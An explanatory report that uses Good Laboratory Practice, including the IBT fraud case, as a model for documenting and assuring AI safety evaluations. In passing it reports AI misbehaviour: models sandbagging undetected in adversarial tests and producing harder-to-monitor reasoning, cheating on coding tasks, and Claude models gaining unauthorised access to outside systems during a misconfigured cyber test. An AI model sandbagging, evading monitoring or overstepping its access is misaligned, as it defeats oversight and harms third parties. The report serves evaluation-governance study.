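# Good Laboratory Practice quality assurance units as a model for assuring AI evaluations

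## What Good Laboratory Practice is and why it was created

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of rules for laboratories that test whether drugs, pesticides, food additives and other chemicals are safe. The tests use animals, plants, cells or instruments; trials on human volunteers come under other rules. The Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted for its member countries (OECD, 1998) define GLP as a quality system for how laboratories plan, perform, monitor, record, archive and report these studies. GLP does not cover whether a study addresses the right scientific question.

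A central part of Good Laboratory Practice is quality assurance (QA), in which people who take no part in a study check that staff followed the written plan and that the report matches the data. Companies that build AI models now run their own safety tests, and readers of the published results mostly have to trust that the companies ran the tests as described. American regulators had to place similar trust in chemical safety studies until the mid-1970s.

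### What the inspectors found

US law requires manufacturers to supply the evidence that their products are safe. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that evidence largely from written reports, and before the 1970s it had little reason to check the work behind them. According to the FDA's instructions to inspectors, when its inspectors visited laboratories, they found that some studies fell short of acceptable practice and that the data could not always support a finding of safety.

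The worst case was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) of Northbrook, Illinois, which manufacturers paid to test their products on animals. *Faking it* (1983), an Amicus Journal investigation that drew on grand jury testimony, reports that IBT performed about 22,000 toxicology studies in a quarter of a century. IBT performed an estimated 35 to 40% of all tests in US private laboratories.

*An Update on FDA's Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (Seaton, 2017) reports that the FDA received a tip in 1975 and that one of its medical officers then read one of the two-year rat studies. The data raised suspicion because they were "unbelievably clean", with no cancer in any of the rats, although old rats often develop it. Inspectors went to Northbrook in April 1976. Staff later described a room they called the Swamp, where a faulty watering system sprayed the cages,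 four inches of water covered the floor, and 80% of the animals in one two-year study died.

IBT's reports concealed problems that ruin a study, such as bad housing. The plan for its rat study of the arthritis drug Naprosyn called for 24 months of feeding, with blood and urine tests during the study and at the end. According to The Amicus Journal, IBT killed the rats after 22 months. Philip Smith, the technician who had to write the report, found blood and urine data only up to month 15. Smith and the manager of the clinical laboratory searched the freezer, the slide files and the time records, and concluded that nobody had done the final tests. Seaton describes what appears to be the same study under its nickname, the "Magic Pencil Study". The tables for the final blood and urine results were blank in the draft but had numbers in them in the finished report.

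Smith also testified about two mouse studies for the chemical company Chemagro. A manager gave Smith a table showing almost no early deaths, but the technician who tended the mice described enormous losses and said a manager had ordered that 1,000 replacement animals be kept out of the records. Too few mice had survived in the comparison group, which was supposed to eat a known carcinogen. Smith said that, on another manager's instructions, the report instead used figures from a different company's study, in which staff had painted the carcinogen on the animals' skin.

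The Special October 1980 Grand Jury charged IBT's president and three colleagues. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that on 21 October 1983 a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud, and two of them also guilty of making false statements to the government. The case concerned studies of only four products, but audits showed that the damage was wider. By Seaton's figures, the FDA invalidated 618 of the 867 IBT studies it audited, or 71%. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticides, rejected 801 tests, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983).

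The same newspaper also reported, in its story on the verdict, that later tests by other laboratories had proved the four products safe. The fraud was still harmful, because a fabricated study gives a regulator no evidence that a product is safe or unsafe. Many pesticides had to be retested, which took years.

The FDA later concluded that the early problems, such as those at IBT, had been "the exception rather than the rule". Its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984), a proposal to simplify the rules, reviewed 710 laboratory inspections. Of the inspection reports, 72% showed few or no substantial departures from GLP and 4% showed major ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the inspections began in 1976, when laboratories already knew that rules were coming. Counting laboratories also understates the harm when one bad laboratory does a third of the work.

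### The rules that followed

The FDA proposed its rules in November 1976, seven months after the visit to Northbrook, and issued them in December 1978. Specialists call them by their citation in federal law, 21 CFR Part 58. Thirty-two of the comments on the proposal asked for guidelines instead of binding rules. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (1978) that the problems were too serious for anything but detailed, enforceable regulations.

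The rules apply to laboratory safety studies that support, or are "intended" to support, an application to the FDA for permission to research or sell a product. Because of the word "intended", a laboratory must decide whether a study counts before it sees the results. The rules don't cover exploratory work, such as a first experiment to find a sensible range of doses. The FDA refused to exempt universities, non-profit laboratories or short tests, reasoning that a safety decision is equally important whoever supplies the data. In 2016 it proposed widening the scope to include tobacco products, among other things, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 58.1 Scope* (1978) did not include this change as of June 2026.

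One passage in the FDA's explanation is directly relevant to AI. Commenters asked whether the agency would also ignore a badly run study that counted against a product. The FDA answered in the Federal Register that it would not, because such a study can reveal an unsuspected hazard even though it cannot prove that a product is free of risk. Good conduct and good records therefore matter most when a study finds no harm. If rats fall ill in a sloppy study, the chemical may well be harmful, but if they stay healthy, the sloppiness itself could be the reason.

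Other regulators followed. On 1 November 1983, the EPA (1983) announced parallel standards for tests of pesticides and toxic substances, and named the allegations against IBT as its reason for proposing them. The OECD's member countries also had a commercial motive, because chemical companies did not want to repeat the same rat study for every government. A US-led expert group started from the FDA's 1976 text, and in 1981 the OECD adopted its Principles (revised in 1997) as part of an agreement that required each member to accept safety data from the others. A further decision in 1989, which Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency summarises, limits this duty to data from countries with a monitoring authority, a government body that inspects laboratories and audits their studies for compliance with GLP.

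### One rat study, from plan to archive

Suppose a company wants to know whether daily doses of its new sweetener harm rats over 90 days. The company is the sponsor, the party that commissions or submits the study. When it hires a laboratory, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) requires it to tell the laboratory that GLP applies. The people who run the laboratory, called the test facility management, provide staff, rooms and equipment, make sure that a QA unit exists, and appoint a study director before work begins. The study director is the one person responsible for the conduct, interpretation and reporting of the study.

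The study officially starts on the day the study director signs the study plan, which the FDA calls the protocol. The plan states the study's purpose, describes the rats (number, strain, sex, age and weight range) and gives each dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It also sets out what will be measured and when, the precautions against bias and the statistical methods. Standard operating procedures (SOPs) are separate written instructions for tasks that recur from study to study, such as weighing a rat or calibrating a balance.

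Staff isolate newly arrived rats until someone has checked their health, then begin dosing. A technician who weighs a rat on day 30 immediately records the weight, with a date and initials. Anyone who later corrects the entry must leave the original figure legible and give a reason. Original records like these are raw data if they are needed to reconstruct and evaluate the study report. Laboratories asked the FDA to let them keep only the data that contributed substantially to a study. The agency refused because a wrong guess about which data to keep could make the study impossible to reconstruct.

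If the study director decides partway through a study to add a blood test, that intended change to the study plan is an amendment and needs a written reason and a dated signature. If a technician forgets to dose a cage, that unintended departure from the plan is a deviation, and the study director must record it and assess its effect on the study. The QA unit inspects critical phases, which are the steps that must be done correctly for the study to be valid, such as mixing doses, and reports to management and the study director.

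At the end, the study director signs a final report, which includes a QA statement, a signed page listing the inspections and the dates on which the QA unit reported its findings. The plan, raw data, tissue specimens and report go into an archive under a named person's control. Because the study ran for more than four weeks, the laboratory also keeps a reserve sample from the batch of sweetener. The sponsor sends the report to the regulator, and inspectors from the monitoring authority can later compare it with the archive. For the products it regulates in the United States, the FDA is both the regulator and the monitoring authority.

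Under these rules, the laboratory would have had to record the missing Naprosyn tests as deviations, and anyone who checked the final tables against the raw data would have found no data for those tests. Managers could still forge the raw data too, but they would have to forge more records and find more people willing to sign them.

Quality assurance is distinct from quality control, which is the routine checking that people do on their own work, as when a technician recalibrates the balance or a colleague rereads a column of typed weights. The OECD Principles make study staff responsible for the quality of their own data and bar QA staff from helping to conduct any study they assure. When a study involves weighing rats, the QA inspector checks, rather than reweighing the animals, whether the technician followed the weighing procedure and whether the records show it.

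### The counterparts in AI

Two kinds of safety test that developers run on large AI models are relevant to this report. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. For example, researchers might give the model a programming task that it can pass only by cheating, and check whether it cheats or reports that it can't complete the task.

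An evaluation's result depends heavily on elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. With weak elicitation, a capable model can look harmless, much as a rat that never received its dose looks healthy. Each run produces a transcript, a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs. When the developer releases the model, it reports the results in a system card, or model card. Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy stating which test results trigger which safeguards. A finding of "no dangerous capability" can therefore determine how a company releases a model, but on the FDA's reasoning, a badly run test cannot support such a negative result.

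The table pairs each part of GLP with its nearest equivalent at an AI developer. The pairings are this report's own and do not come from a regulator or a developer. "None settled" means that developers have no common equivalent, though a single company may have something similar.

| In GLP | Nearest AI counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The developer that releases the model | Close |
| Test facility management | Heads of the developer's evaluation and safety teams, or of an outside testing organisation | Partial |
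| Study director | The researcher who leads an evaluation, often without sole formal responsibility for it | Partial |
| QA unit | None settled | None |
| Monitoring authority | Government AI institutes and outside evaluators, which mainly test models and do not routinely audit a developer's own studies | Partial |
| Test item and its batch (the sweetener) | The exact version of the model under test | Close |
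| Test system (the rats) | None: the model is both the thing under test and the thing that testers observe | None |
| Study plan | Evaluation plan | Partial |
| Amendments and deviation records | Change histories of code and notes on failed or repeated runs | Partial |
| SOPs | Shared testing software and its instructions | Partial |
| Raw data | Transcripts, scores, settings and the code that produced them | Close |
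| Final report | The system card, which covers many evaluations at once | Partial |
| QA statement | None settled | None |
| Archive | The developer's stored logs and model versions | Partial |

The left-hand column doesn't include safety frameworks because GLP has no equivalent. A toxicologist or regulator decides how much liver damage in rats is too much, and the GLP rules do not govern that decision.

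In AI, the sponsor and the test facility are often the same company, an arrangement GLP has always allowed. The FDA's definition of a sponsor includes a laboratory that both initiates and conducts a study, and of the 425 American laboratories on the agency's list in 1984, 165 belonged to sponsors. IBT, by contrast, was an outside contractor. GLP requires the people who check a study to be independent of the people who run it, but both may work for the company whose product is being tested.

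## What AI developers document and report about their safety evaluations

An AI developer writes its own system card and decides most of what goes into it, although some laws now require certain contents. A reader who doubts the card usually has nothing else to check it against, whereas a regulator who doubts a toxicology report can send inspectors to the archive to compare it with the raw data.

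To judge a test result, a reader needs to know which version of the model the company tested, with what settings and how many times. The reader also needs to know who or what graded the answers, how well people do on the same task, what score would have counted as dangerous, and whether staff discarded any runs or departed from their plan. Developers report some of these things much better than others.

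### What the cards contain

The documents differ in length and purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and assesses weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 has about 40 pages, roughly a dozen of them on safety, and xAI says the card is mainly meant to describe what the model can do. Some companies also split the material between documents. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, for example, puts full results in its safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards.

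Developers save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and the checkpoint they test may not be the one they release. xAI states that its Grok 4.6 results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless the model card notes otherwise. For an earlier coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, xAI (2025) reports that it ran most safety tests on the final checkpoint but used a near-release one to test dual-use abilities, which could help attackers as well as ordinary users. These statements are useful, but outsiders cannot confirm them.

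Developers usually surround a model with safeguards, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company ran many of its safety tests without these safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes using a variant with reduced safety training to test how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. This was sensible because a model that refuses to take part reveals little about what it could do, but nobody outside the company can repeat the test unless Anthropic provides the variant.

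OpenAI also warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and that its graders, datasets and policies change over time. A reader who finds different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol in two cards therefore can't tell whether the model changed, the test changed or somebody made a mistake.

Test settings can change a model's score substantially. On EEBench, a test of circuit design, xAI reports that Grok 4.6 scored 53.0% at the "high" level of reasoning effort and 60.0% at the next level up. On CursorBench, a programming test, the same change added less than one point. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI states that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which matches most everyday use, and capability tests at the highest, which gives an upper bound. Because this rule is clear, readers who know it can see that the safety and capability results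 describe the model under different conditions.

OpenAI also reports 95% confidence intervals for tests on a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In a harder version, an attacker can try repeatedly, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. The company also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers know the sample size but can't examine the tasks or the flags.

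Human graders bring another difficulty. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter reviews each major system card, quoted Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Teams had used the model to work on research scenarios, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. According to the quoted passages, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. In the virus scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

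An uplift trial measures the difference in performance between people who have the model and people who don't, rather than relying on experts' opinions about a hypothetical outcome. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, reports that Anthropic ran an uplift trial of Claude 4 Opus on acquiring biological weapons. Such trials take more people and time than asking experts.

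### Thresholds, and who decides when a model crosses one

A threshold is most convincing when the company sets it before seeing the score. In a 2025 version of its safety framework, Google described "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. A model that reaches this threshold might reach a critical capability level, Google's term for a dangerous level of ability, before the next round of tests. In a passage of the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, Google reported that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. This at least shows that Google treats the alert and the final judgment as separate steps.

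Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. It placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Mowshowitz agreed with the same decision about Mythos 5.2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether the company would have kept the threshold in place if the model had done better.

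Companies revise their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Announcing such a change is good practice. It resembles a GLP amendment if the company also explains why it made the change and makes it before running the test.

When a developer chose its measure matters most if the result falls close to a threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. Mowshowitz cites a later estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz also rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomy. When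 estimates are this close to two, the choice of measure can determine the outcome, so readers would need evidence that Anthropic chose its measure before it knew the result.

### What the company left out

A model or system card can mislead readers if it leaves out tests that the company's staff ran. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a study of how outsiders assess the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) concluded that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

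The companies do publish unflattering results. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that in adversarial tests the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. Anthropic reports that in one set of agent tests Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. These admissions are a reason to trust a developer somewhat more, but readers can't tell from them whether it disclosed every bad result, just as readers of IBT's reports couldn't tell that mice had been replaced.

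### Corrected, late and missing reports

Several cards now open with a change log, a dated list of what the company altered after publication. The table draws on the logs in Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in the Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards.

| Model | Card published (2026) | Changed | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 8 April | Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings |
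| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 11 June | Anthropic relabelled figures that named the wrong model and corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one test |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 17 August | xAI corrected results on four evaluations, including tests of hacking, self-harm and honesty |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 9 and 22 September | OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, removed a chart and revised scores on a health test that it had misconfigured |

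A colleague with access to the underlying data could have caught the wrong labels and the misattributed quotation before publication by comparing the draft with its sources. A GLP quality assurance unit makes this comparison when it audits a final report. The misconfigured health test would have been harder to catch, because the published scores may have matched the data perfectly. A checker would have had to compare the settings of the run with the intended ones.

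Readers of OpenAI's original card had no clear account of which alignment tests resembled tasks the model was trained on until the company clarified this six days after release. This matters because a model trained on tasks much like those in a test may behave well in the test but not in new situations.

The log entries for Grok 4.6 and for the health test omit the old scores and the size of the change. A reader who did not save the first edition can't tell whether the correction made the model look safer or more dangerous. In a GLP laboratory, anyone who corrects raw data must leave the original entry legible. Still, a developer that publishes corrections is easier to trust than one that publishes none, because a developer without a change log may still have made errors.

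Other disputes have concerned safety reports that were published late or not at all. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite its earlier public commitments. Google later published one, which a governance expert criticised as meagre. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had declined that spring to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025), xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card. The version now available, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), is dated August.

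The cases from 2026 are less clear. AI CERTS's *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push* reports that xAI released Grok 4.20 to outside developers on 10 March 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, four weeks later, though that might be the date of a revised edition. xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed card for each of its frontier models, but the statement sets no deadline.

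Whether Google was late in publishing its account of Gemini 4 Argon's safety work depends on whether a limited preview counts as a release. Google gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). It published the safety account two weeks later, on 13 October (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The deadline should arguably be even earlier, since developers use new models internally before releasing them. OpenAI, for instance, now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its own staff may use them widely.

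Leading Chinese AI companies have published no safety results for most of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Nine of those 31 models had results by launch day. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models it reviewed, though the companies may have tested some of them privately. The count also gives minor and flagship releases equal weight, so it doesn't measure how much of the risk went unreported.

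### Reporting standards and transparency scores

Several groups have tried to define what a good report contains. STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, covers chemical and biological evaluations. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for designing, running and documenting tests of general-purpose AI models.

More recent guidance, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, and why, before they run anything. If they adjust the procedure along the way, for example by rewriting prompts so that the model refuses less often, they should document what they changed in each round, why, and how it affected the results. GLP's requirements for amendments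 are similar. When software grades the answers, the guidance recommends checking a representative sample against human judgment.

The guidance addresses outside evaluators and covers only automatically graded tests. It leaves out studies of how much a model helps people, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the special problems of testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. Much of the evidence developers now use to make decisions about dangerous capabilities and alignment falls into these categories.

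Other projects score what companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University, gave ten major developers an average of 37 points out of 100 in its 2023 edition, according to The AI Downside's *What an AI Model Card Actually Tells You* (2026). The index covers far more than safety tests, including disclosure of the copyright status of training data, for which no company earned a point. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison is more useful here because it focuses on dangerous-capability tests. On biology and chemistry, the institute credited Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus with a high level of detail, more than ten evaluations, and both human and AI baselines. It rated Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and found that DeepSeek had reported nothing on the subject for its R1 model. All three companies have released newer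 models since, so the ratings are out of date. A newer project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, turns the disclosures into trading cards so that readers can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting.

Such transparency scores put useful pressure on companies that publish little, but they all measure how much a company has published, not whether it is accurate, so a detailed report can score well and still be wrong. A scorer who had read both versions of IBT's rat study would have rated the finished report above the honest draft with its blank tables.

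### Why developers withhold detail

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information, in part because some of it is hazardous. A full transcript in which a model helps an expert through a difficult step in making a pathogen could serve as instructions for someone else. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A description of how testers got the best performance out of a model may reveal to competitors how the company builds its products. Brundage and colleagues argue for much more outside scrutiny but accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential.

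AI models are trained on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If test questions appear there, a later model may have been trained on the answers, and its score will then overstate its ability. Evaluators call this contamination, and the International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce it. Chemical safety studies don't have this problem, because publishing a study plan doesn't change how test animals respond to a chemical.

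These reasons justify withholding the contents of a test, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding facts about how the company ran it. Publishing the number of runs, the number that staff excluded and the date on which managers set a threshold would not help terrorists or compromise the test. Elicitation is a harder case, because the details can be both commercially valuable and essential for judging the result.

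### Three kinds of gap

What a reader can't check falls into three groups, and each needs a different remedy.

Some facts about evaluations are never recorded. For example, a researcher might stop a run because the software seems faulty, start again and report only the second score. If nobody noted why the first run was stopped, nobody can later establish whether the software was faulty or the first score was unwelcome.

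The company has other information on file but hasn't published it, such as transcripts, private test questions and the redacted passages of Anthropic's Risk Report. Anthropic includes a section on the scope of its redactions, so readers at least know that something is missing. Often, though, an outsider can't tell whether a record is unpublished or never existed. For example, Anthropic may have recorded the score that would have triggered CB-2 in an internal document, or it may never have chosen one.

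Developers publish the remaining facts, but outsiders cannot check them. These include xAI's statement about the final checkpoint and OpenAI's count of flags in 54,000 simulated tasks.

A quality assurance unit could help most by checking published statements that outsiders can't verify. Its staff work inside the company, so they could compare the checkpoint named in the test logs with the one on sale, or recount the flags, without exposing any secrets. Readers would still have to trust the unit, but trusting named people who did not run the test and who signed a statement of what they inspected is better than trusting the team that did.

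A quality assurance unit would have less effect on which records stay unpublished, because managers decide what to release. It could confirm that a public summary fairly reflects the confidential files, including the failed and repeated runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving a similar task to external auditors, who would see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

Missing records are the hardest problem to fix. An inspector who arrives during a study and finds that nobody is recording why runs are repeated can insist that the team start, but can't recover the reasons for earlier repeats. The inspector also needs a written plan to compare the work with. If the team never recorded how many runs it intended to do, or which score would count as a failure, an inspector can't later show that the team changed its plans.

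## Written study plans, amendments and deviation records

An inspector who suspects that a GLP laboratory changed its methods during a study can compare its records with the signed study plan. Section 58.120 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the plan to state the study's objectives and "all methods for the conduct of the study". The plan must describe the animals, doses, measurements and statistics, and name the sponsor, the laboratory and the animal supplier. It must also list the records staff will keep and explain how they will tell the animals apart.

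The plan must also set limits for any contaminants in the feed that could interfere with the study. This is a useful model for AI evaluations because the laboratory has to decide in advance what would spoil a result. If someone finds traces of a pesticide in the feed on day 60, the study director can compare the amount with the limit.

The OECD Principles list much the same information, plus the proposed dates of the experiment and the reason for choosing the test system. The FDA's current list doesn't include that reason. An AI evaluation would need it, because a reader has to know why success at a simulated task is evidence about a real attack.

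Under the OECD Principles, the study director approves the plan with a dated signature and QA staff check that it complies with GLP. Management and the sponsor must also approve it if national law requires them to. Under the American rules, the plan includes the study director's dated signature and the date of the sponsor's approval.

In the United States, a study starts when the study director signs the plan. The FDA added this rule in 1987 after a commenter asked for a definition. Staff can revise the draft freely before the signature, but afterwards they must document every change. The laboratory enters the study in its master schedule, a list of all its studies, on the day of the signature. It must also keep the records of studies it abandons, so a manager who drops a study because they dislike the early results can't lawfully erase the records.

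### Changes and mistakes

An amendment is an intended change to the study plan, while a deviation is an unintended departure from it, and the two are recorded differently. Suppose that on day 20 of the 90-day sweetener study, the rats on the highest dose are eating less than the others, and the study director decides to have technicians weigh every rat's food daily instead of weekly. This is an amendment, so the director writes down the change and the reason, signs and dates the page, and keeps it with the study plan.

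On day 45 a technician misreads the calendar and leaves ten blood samples until the next day. This is a deviation. The technician records the true date. The study director then explains the mistake, judges whether the one-day delay could have affected the results, and dates the entry, which stays with the raw data. Nobody changes the plan to say day 46, because that would make the mistake look deliberate.

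The American rules use the word "deviation" more loosely than the OECD Principles do. They require the study director to authorise any deviation from an SOP, which implies that the deviation is deliberate. The study director must also make sure that staff note unexpected events when they happen and document what they did in response. The final report must include any changes to the plan and describe everything that may have affected the quality of the data.

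After signing the final report, the study director can correct it only through an amendment that identifies the passage, gives the reason and is signed and dated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 offers a partial parallel. Six days after publishing the card, Anthropic changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the correction means the model could work for much longer than the original wording implied. The change log gives the date, the section and both wordings, but not the reason or the person responsible.

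### One plan for many tests

Laboratories often repeat a test on one chemical after another, and writing a complete plan each time is wasteful. In 1987 the FDA accepted "umbrella" protocols, which cover several experiments at once. These can be tests of several products at the same time by a common procedure, such as a test for genetic mutations, or studies of a single product in different test systems.

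One commenter feared that umbrella protocols would be too brief to guarantee good data, or so long that staff would lose track of the amendments. The FDA agreed that a complex protocol might be harder to manage, but expected it to be more efficient than several closely related ones. It made umbrella protocols optional and left the laboratory responsible for any study spoiled by an inadequate protocol.

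The OECD allows a general study plan for short-term studies that use routine techniques. The laboratory writes this plan once, then adds a short supplement for each study with details such as the test item and the starting date. OECD guidance requires only the study director's dated signature on the supplement.

Both arrangements would suit AI developers. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested seven of them on two simulated computer networks, in 122 runs. This exercise resembles the FDA's first kind of umbrella study. A developer that repeats the same tests on every new model could use a general plan and add a one-page supplement naming the model version and any unusual settings.

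The commenter's worry about amendments would still apply. If a developer changes the grading software in its general plan, scores from before and after the change may no longer be comparable, and the amendment should identify every evaluation it affects. The OECD's option would suit a routine test, such as a set of automatically graded questions, but an uplift trial that lasts several months needs its own plan.

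### A one-page evaluation plan

The plan below is invented. It adapts the study plan to a test of whether a model can break into a company's network.

| Item | Entry in the evaluation plan |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the model can take over a defended company network without human help |
| Model | Checkpoint 0914, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files, with cyber safeguards off |
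| Task | Obtain a secret file that only an administrator can open. The model starts outside the network, with no passwords and no internet access |
| Reason for the task | The network has common business defences and no deliberately planted weakness |
| Elicitation budget | Highest reasoning setting; up to 100 million tokens a run; prompts and tools fixed after two weeks of practice on a different network |
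| Number of runs | 12 |
| Grader | Software checks for the file. Two people who did not build the test read every successful transcript |
| Exclusions | Only for technical faults. A person who has not seen the model's progress decides, and staff repeat the run. The report lists every excluded run |
| Threshold and consequence | One success: no release without the stricter cyber safeguards. No successes: an outside tester repeats the evaluation before release |
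| Approval | Evaluation lead signs on 1 October; head of safety signs on 2 October; first run on 5 October |

The plan has to identify the exact checkpoint because a product's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the newsletter modelrepublic, describes a dispute over an updated version of Google's Deep Think. Google pointed to tests of an earlier model, but the newsletter inferred from a release a week later that the update already ran on a new model.

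The elicitation budget can determine an evaluation's result. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run when AISI tested it on a hardened network in 2026. A limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of its successful runs.

The number of runs matters most when a model fails. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If runs are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 34% chance of failing three in a row (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) and a 1.4% chance of failing 12 in a row. But a model that succeeds 10% of the time still has a 28% chance of failing all 12, so the invented plan requires a second test after 12 failures instead of treating them as proof of safety.

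A plan can replace the fixed number with a rule for when to stop. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimates are precise or stable enough. The team should choose the rule before the first run. Otherwise, someone could stop as soon as the score looked convenient.

The plan for a trial of biological uplift would need a few different entries. It would give the number of volunteers, how staff assign them to work with or without the model, and how long each volunteer has. It would also state whether the graders know which group a volunteer was in, and how the team will count people who drop out.

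The team running the cyber test might then keep the following log.

| Entry | What changed or happened | Reason or cause | Effect and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment 1, 7 October | The budget rises to 200 million tokens a run | The model was still making progress when the first four runs ended | The team does 12 new runs and reports the first four separately |
| Deviation 1, 12 October | The model could reach internal services from the start of every run | Somebody configured a router wrongly | The results can't show whether the model could break in from outside. The team reports them as attacks by an intruder who already has a foothold |
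| Deviation 2, 14 October | The last run ended early and staff did not repeat it | The test computers failed and the booking had run out | The team reports 11 completed runs and describes how far the model got in the twelfth |

The evaluation lead signs the amendment before the new runs begin. The lead has already seen some results, which would be a worry if the change made the model look safer. But this change makes the model more likely to cross the threshold, so the company has less reason to want it. An amendment that cut the budget or raised the threshold after four promising runs would need a much better explanation.

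### Departures in real evaluations

Both deviations in the log are based on real ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Zorz, a wrongly configured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that an unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs.

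The test shows that the models could get from a foothold, without any passwords, to full control of the network, but because of the router error it doesn't show that they could have entered from outside. The error also makes the result for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more informative, because Sol failed every attempt despite the head start. According to Thesis9, AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version of the network.

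AISI also ran the test with a Windows security feature turned off because it worked badly in the simulation. If the team knew this when it wrote the plan, turning the feature off was part of the design. If the team found out later, a GLP laboratory would have written an amendment. The distinction matters less here because AISI disclosed that the feature was off, but a reader with the plan and its amendments could tell when the decision was made.

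Staff can record a deviation only if they notice it. In cyber evaluations built by an outside partner, Anthropic's Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them on 30 July. In August it found the fourth, which dated from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

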